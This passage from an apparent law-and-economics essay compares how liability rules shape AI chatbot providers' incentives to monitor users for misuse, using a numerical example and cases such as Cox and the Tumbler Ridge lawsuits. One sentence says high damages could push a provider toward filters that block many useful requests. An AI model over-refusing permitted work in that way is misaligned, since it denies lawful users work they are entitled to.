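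A strict version of *Napster*'s policing rule would make the provider pay for every misuse it failed to stop. Without the monitor, the provider would pay for all 100, or $5 million. With the monitor, it would pay $1.5 million for 30 misuses plus the cost of the monitor, for a total of $2.5 million. If a court excused the 20 undetected misuses because of the system's limits, that total would fall to $1.5 million.

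Under negligence law, if the provider owes the victims a duty of care and a reasonable company would have bought the monitor, a provider without one pays $3.5 million for the 70 uses the monitor would have stopped. A provider with one pays the $1 million for the monitor, plus $500,000 for the 10 uses that its staff saw and carelessly let pass. Finally, a legislature could create a safe harbor that excuses any provider that monitors and leaves the others subject to negligence law.

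| Rule | Cost with the monitor | Cost without it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for known incidents | $1.5 million | $0 | No monitor |
| Strict policing | $2.5 million | $5 million | Monitor |
| Intent | $1 million | $0 | No monitor |
| Negligence | $1.5 million | $3.5 million | Monitor |
| Safe harbor for those who monitor, negligence for the rest | $1 million | $3.5 million | Monitor |

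The monitor costs $1 million and prevents $3.5 million of harm, so it is worth having regardless of the law. But the knowledge and intent rules still make it cheaper for the provider not to monitor.

Under the knowledge rule, monitoring costs the provider $1.5 million more than not monitoring. Most of that, $1 million, is the price of the monitor and has nothing to do with evidence. Even if the provider stopped every incident it saw, it would save money by not monitoring. But once it has a monitor, the rule gives it a good reason to act on what it sees, because stopping any of the 10 incidents would save it $50,000. The provider also pays more under this rule if it improves detection without improving enforcement. A monitor that stopped the same 70 uses but also saw the other 30 would cost it $2.5 million.

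### When the provider cannot be sure of the rule

Refusing to monitor might not protect a provider from liability, because a court may find willful blindness and treat the provider as knowing about all 100 uses. The expected cost of not monitoring is then $5 million multiplied by the chance of that finding. At 30 percent, this equals the $1.5 million cost of monitoring, and above 30 percent monitoring is cheaper. If the court would attribute to the provider only the 80 uses that the monitor would have stopped or seen, the chance would have to exceed 37.5 percent for monitoring to be cheaper.

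That chance depends heavily on the court. Judge Posner's approach in *Aimster* would make the finding fairly likely, while the Second Circuit's approach in *Viacom* would make it unlikely for a provider that had no reason to suspect any particular user. The finding has hardly mattered to contributory infringement claims since *Cox*.

Negligence is uncertain for a different reason. Courts have not settled when a chatbot provider owes a duty to people its users hurt. Because a court might not recognise the duty, the provider discounts the damages it expects both with and without the monitor, but it pays for the monitor regardless. In the example, monitoring is cheaper if the chance that a court recognises the duty is more than one in three, so a lawyer who thought the plaintiffs would probably lose could still sensibly recommend it.

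A provider also uses the same monitor for several kinds of misuse. Suppose 60 of the 100 uses are copyright infringements subject to the intent rule and 40 are injuries subject to negligence, and the monitor works equally well on both. The provider pays $1.2 million with the monitor and $1.4 million without it, so monitoring is worthwhile even though most of the misuse carries no liability, unless the provider can buy a cheaper monitor that detects only dangerous users.

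### What the example leaves out

Customers and employees may leave a company whose product keeps appearing in news stories about crimes, so concern for its reputation can justify a monitor even when the law does not. Under the intent rule, the monitor would pay for itself if each of the 70 uses it stopped would have cost the provider about $14,300 in lost business. Reputation is a less reliable incentive when the victims are strangers and nobody can trace the harm to the model.

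False alarms reduce the benefit of monitoring. Under negligence the monitor saves the provider $2 million, so it would still be worth buying if the provider lost no more than that in revenue from wrongly blocked customers. But the provider's calculation leaves out most of the harm to people who are wrongly blocked or reported.

Jung Ho-sun (2026), a lawyer writing for the Korean news site iNews24, points out that a provider in South Korea could be accused of negligence if it does not report a user and of violating privacy law if it does. Korean law lets a company disclose personal data when someone's life or safety is in urgent danger, but the company and the user may disagree about whether the danger was urgent. Jung also finds it paradoxical for a provider that monitored its users to bear heavier responsibility than one that saw nothing.

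A provider might try to avoid the paradox by detecting misuse without keeping records, for example with a filter that blocks a request and keeps no record of it. If that kept the 10 unstopped incidents from counting as known, monitoring under the knowledge rule would still cost $1 million, down from $1.5 million. The provider would also lose the evidence that it had been careful. And it would struggle to recognise dangers that emerge slowly, which OpenAI says may become clear only from a pattern across several conversations.

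Finally, the developer could release the model's files and stop hosting it. This would largely remove its exposure under the policing rule, though it could still face other claims. In the example, hosting costs at least $2.5 million under strict policing and $1.5 million under negligence. A developer that earned less than that from hosting would do better to release the files, if it faced no liability afterwards. A stricter rule for hosted models therefore makes those that remain hosted safer, but it may lead some developers to stop hosting and lose the ability to monitor.

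### What economic models add

Economists have studied a similar decision for social networks and online marketplaces. In *Holding Platforms Liable*, Hua and Spier (2024) model a platform that charges businesses, such as advertisers, each time they interact with a user. Some of the businesses are harmful, and the platform can spend money on auditing, which means detecting and blocking the harmful ones.

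Their formula for the platform's profit implies that, at a given price, the platform keeps increasing its audit effort *e* until

c′(e) = λ(θw − p)

Here c′(e) is the cost of a little more effort, λ is the share of businesses that are harmful, θ is the chance that an interaction with one of them causes harm, w is what the platform must pay for that harm, and p is the price it charges. A platform with no liability does no auditing. If a harmful advertiser pays $2 per interaction and each interaction has a 1 percent chance of causing harm, a platform that owes $100 for that harm expects to pay $1 in damages and would rather keep the customer. If it owed $500, it would expect to pay $5 and would have a reason to look for such advertisers.

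Hua and Spier conclude that platform liability is useful when wrongdoers cannot pay for all the harm they do, but unnecessary if they can pay and the law makes them. Much AI misuse fits the first case, since many abusive users are anonymous or have little money, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker is dead. The basic model assumes that users suffer the harm, but Hua and Spier say the analysis is the same if the victims are bystanders.

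They also find that the best level of liability may be lower than the harm that wrongdoers leave unpaid. The platform does not receive all the benefits that businesses get from using it, so very high damages can lead it to audit too much. The equivalent for an AI provider would be a filter so strict that it blocked many useful requests to avoid a few that could lead to large damages.

The basic model assumes that the court awards damages when harm occurs, whatever the platform knew, so auditing can only reduce what the platform pays. This resembles the strict policing rule in the example, and it leaves out the worry that monitoring records will be used against the developer. In *Platform Liability Rules*, Hua and Spier (2023) find that both strict liability and negligence can lead platforms to take socially efficient measures. Similarly, the provider in the example buys the monitor under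 either rule.

Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2019), in *Rethinking Liability Rules for Online Hosting Platforms*, argue that platforms left to themselves may monitor too little, because some of the harm falls on other people. At the time, the EU's e-commerce directive used a rule based on knowledge, which protected hosting services that were unaware of illegal material. But the EU's highest court had denied this protection to services that played too active a role, so a platform could worry that monitoring would make it look active.

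Lefouili and Madio (2022), in *The economics of platform liability*, say the directive gave platforms "perverse incentives" not to monitor because it had no Good Samaritan clause to protect voluntary moderation. Article 7 of the Digital Services Act now provides one, but the example suggests that such a clause does less than its supporters might hope. If a provider that monitored lost its protection for everything it failed to stop, monitoring would cost $2.5 million and not monitoring would cost nothing. With a Good Samaritan clause, monitoring costs $1.5 million, because the provider still has to pay for the 10 incidents it saw and ignored. The clause removes a penalty for monitoring but doesn't give the provider a reason to monitor. Buiten and colleagues recommend combining it with a negligence rule, which does.

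Other models are less favourable to liability. Hua and Spier cite work on retail platforms in which liability often makes products less safe. In one model, buyers who expect the platform to compensate them care less about whether a product is safe, so sellers gain less from a good reputation. Madio, Lefouili and Jeon, in *Platform Liability and Innovation*, find that making a platform liable for counterfeits can reduce innovation by the brand owners it is supposed to protect, if the platform raises their commission to pay for the extra screening. An AI provider could similarly pass the cost of monitoring on to its lawful users.

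All these results depend on the models' assumptions, but *Cox* makes it possible to test one prediction with data. If liability for known infringement was an important reason to filter copyrighted material, providers' copyright filters should have weakened after March 2026 compared with their filters for nudity or malware, which the decision did not affect. The comparison would be imperfect because direct infringement claims also give providers a reason to filter.

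### What providers do, and the reasons they give

AI companies already look for many kinds of misuse that bring them little obvious legal risk. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in February 2026 it had closed the accounts of romance scammers, users with ties to the Chinese police, and people running influence campaigns, one of which tried to discredit Japan's prime minister. OpenAI's own report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), also describes an earlier investment scam that often targeted American men in their 40s who worked in medicine, by replying to their social media posts about golf.

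Reports like these show that a company is looking for misuse, but not how much it misses, because the company chooses the cases. A plaintiff can also learn from them what the company's investigators can find. OpenAI publishes them, so it presumably thinks the benefits, including a better reputation, are worth the legal risk.

Child sexual abuse material is a better test of whether a knowledge rule discourages searching. The federal reporting duty works much like the knowledge rule in the example, because it covers only what a provider finds. OpenAI searches, and it made 126,597 reports to the national clearinghouse in the first half of 2026 (OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*). The number of offenders is probably smaller, because OpenAI may send several reports about one user or one picture. The comparison with other misuse is limited because federal law largely protects a provider from lawsuits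 over these reports, and few companies would want anyone to know that they had chosen not to look.

OpenAI's referrals to the police have increased sharply. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, it typically made 15 to 30 a year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. It made more than 200 between July and September 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). If both figures are right, OpenAI referred about seven to 13 times as many cases in those three months as it used to in a year.

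The lawsuits may have contributed to this, since the families of the Tumbler Ridge victims first sued in April. But O'Leary's letter to the Canadian government shows that OpenAI had begun changing its referral procedures months before the shooting. Canadian ministers were also pressing the company, and it may have had more users to review. Comparing one company's totals before and after a shooting cannot show how much each of these causes contributed. Rijo notes that OpenAI did not say how many of the referrals led to arrests, or how many users or conversations they came from.

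O'Leary also wrote to the government that under the new procedures OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. The plaintiffs will probably quote this, and may ask why the company did not recheck old bans when it loosened its criteria for referral. Improving its standards can therefore expose a company to questions about every case it closed under the old ones.

OpenAI's main stated reason for not reporting more people is privacy. About a dozen employees discussed the Tumbler Ridge account in 2025, and some urged managers to contact the police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. At a meeting about how often to alert the authorities, the company's lawyers argued for protecting users' privacy, Inshorts reports. The lawyers may also have been thinking about liability, but that is a guess. The disagreement was about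 what to do after finding a dangerous user, not about whether to monitor.

Privacy is a real concern here. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom police arrested after OpenAI passed information to the FBI. He was accused of discussing plans to kill his young son, and he denies guilt. He spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer says OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies; if so, whoever judged the messages had only half of the conversation.

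Governments also request providers' records. OpenAI received 309 government requests for user data in the second half of 2025 and 794 in the first half of 2026. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for the content of conversations. These requests give a company a privacy reason to delete logs quickly, separate from the risk that plaintiffs might use them.

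Developers' retention terms do not suggest that fear of lawsuits is their main influence. Anthropic keeps the scores assigned to flagged chats for up to seven years, which would be a strange choice for a company mostly worried about creating evidence. OpenAI exempts approved customers from its logs, which does reduce the evidence it holds, but businesses with confidential data have an obvious reason to want that exemption.

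None of these documents shows a provider reducing its monitoring because it feared liability. A company that did so would be unlikely to announce it, and evidence would more likely emerge from internal emails in a lawsuit. A provider that hires too few reviewers could also end up monitoring less without anyone deciding to. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. Such a backlog would create little liability under a rule that counts only what employees have read, but could create a great deal under negligence.

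OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end chats in which a user seems fixated on violence, and may temporarily pause an account after several such chats (Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026)). In the example's terms, this could move some incidents from the group the provider sees to the group it stops. But ending a chat may not prevent an attack, just as the ban did not prevent the one in the Tumbler Ridge case.

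### Anderson's test of reasonable alternatives

Anderson proposes holding developers liable for passing up reasonable alternatives, which would bring negligence-like reasoning into copyright. His "RAD-plus" test extends the "reasonable alternative design" test from product liability to cover company policies and processes. The copyright scholars Menell and Nimmer had earlier suggested replacing the *Sony* rule with the design test. They thought Sony would still have won under that test, because the feasible changes to its recorder would have hurt lawful users and done little for copyright owners.

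A judge would weigh how much a measure reduces infringement against its cost and how much less useful it makes the model. In the example, a $1 million monitor that prevents $3.5 million of harm easily passes. The developer could reasonably decline an improved version that cost another $1 million but stopped only 10 more uses, preventing another $500,000 of harm. Considering cost is an advantage over *Napster*'s "fullest extent", which does not mention it.

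Anderson himself raises the main objection, which is that companies may avoid inventing safety measures "for fear of being saddled with them in the future". A laboratory that invents a much better filter proves that such a filter is feasible, and may then have to use it. He thinks this worry is stronger in copyright than in ordinary product safety, because customers want safe products but some of them want a model that infringes. If outside firms and academics do much of the work on filters, AI companies cannot hold back progress by refusing to do it, but they often can if filters have to be built inside the companies that own the models.

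Anderson thought judges were more likely than Congress to adopt his test. After *Cox* that seems unrealistic, because a lower court cannot hold a developer contributorily liable for an unreasonable design when the Supreme Court requires intent. Congress would have to act, and it might prefer a version that gives developers something in return.

### Safe harbors for providers that monitor

Anderson describes such a version, in which a developer that took reasonable precautions against infringement would get some protection from vicarious liability. It would then no longer be worse off for keeping the ongoing relationship with users that makes monitoring possible. In the example, a full safe harbor saves a provider $500,000 compared with a negligence rule and gives it more certainty about what it must do.

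He does not think Congress can simply copy the DMCA. The DMCA's condition about terminating repeat infringers is hard to apply to a chatbot that people can use without an account. Notices from copyright owners would not help much, because an owner usually cannot see what a chatbot has produced for someone else. By the time the owner finds a copy on another website, its source may be unknown.

The strongest objection to a safe harbor is that a provider has little legal reason to do more than the minimum once it qualifies. Suppose that for another $200,000 it could stop the 20 uses that its monitor misses. Doing so would save it $1 million under strict policing but nothing under the safe harbor, which would also spare it from paying for the 10 incidents it saw and ignored. A legislature could require providers to act on what they find and could raise the technical standard over time, as Anderson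 suggests, but providers would then lose some of the certainty that made the safe harbor attractive.

A fixed standard could also favour large companies. Buiten and colleagues warn that monitoring requirements may burden small entrants disproportionately, and a $1 million monitor would take up a much larger share of a start-up's budget than of OpenAI's. This kind of safe harbor would also protect only services that read what their users write, whereas the DMCA protects services that choose not to monitor, partly for the sake of privacy.

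### Limits on safety records as evidence

Congress could instead restrict how plaintiffs use monitoring records. Federal evidence law already stops plaintiffs from proving fault with evidence of most repairs made after an injury, and a new rule could similarly protect flags, reviews and error rates that existed before the injury. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 is a partial precedent from medicine. Under it, certain reports that hospitals prepare for outside safety organisations are privileged, but patients' ordinary medical records are not.

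Keeping monitoring records out of evidence would make it harder for injured people to prove their claims. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, for example, the reviewers' notes and any recommendation to call the police may be the only good evidence of whether OpenAI acted carelessly. A provider might also want to use its own records to show that it was careful, and it would be unfair to let only one side use them.

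The example suggests that the benefit would be fairly small. If plaintiffs could not use the provider's records of the 10 incidents it saw, monitoring would cost $1 million under both the knowledge rule and negligence. Not monitoring would still cost less under the knowledge rule, and under negligence the provider would have bought the monitor anyway. The protection would save the provider $500,000 without changing its decision under either rule. It could matter in closer cases, because monitoring would become worthwhile once the chance of a willful blindness finding reached 20 percent, rather than 30 percent.

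A narrower rule might protect studies of how often a classifier fails but still let plaintiffs see the file on a particular user. Engineers could then measure failures more freely, and victims would keep the evidence they need most. But the two kinds of record overlap, because engineers study failures by reading the conversations where they happened. If a report on the classifier described a conversation with someone who later attacked a school, a judge would have to decide whether to treat the report as a safety study or as evidence of what the company knew about the attacker.
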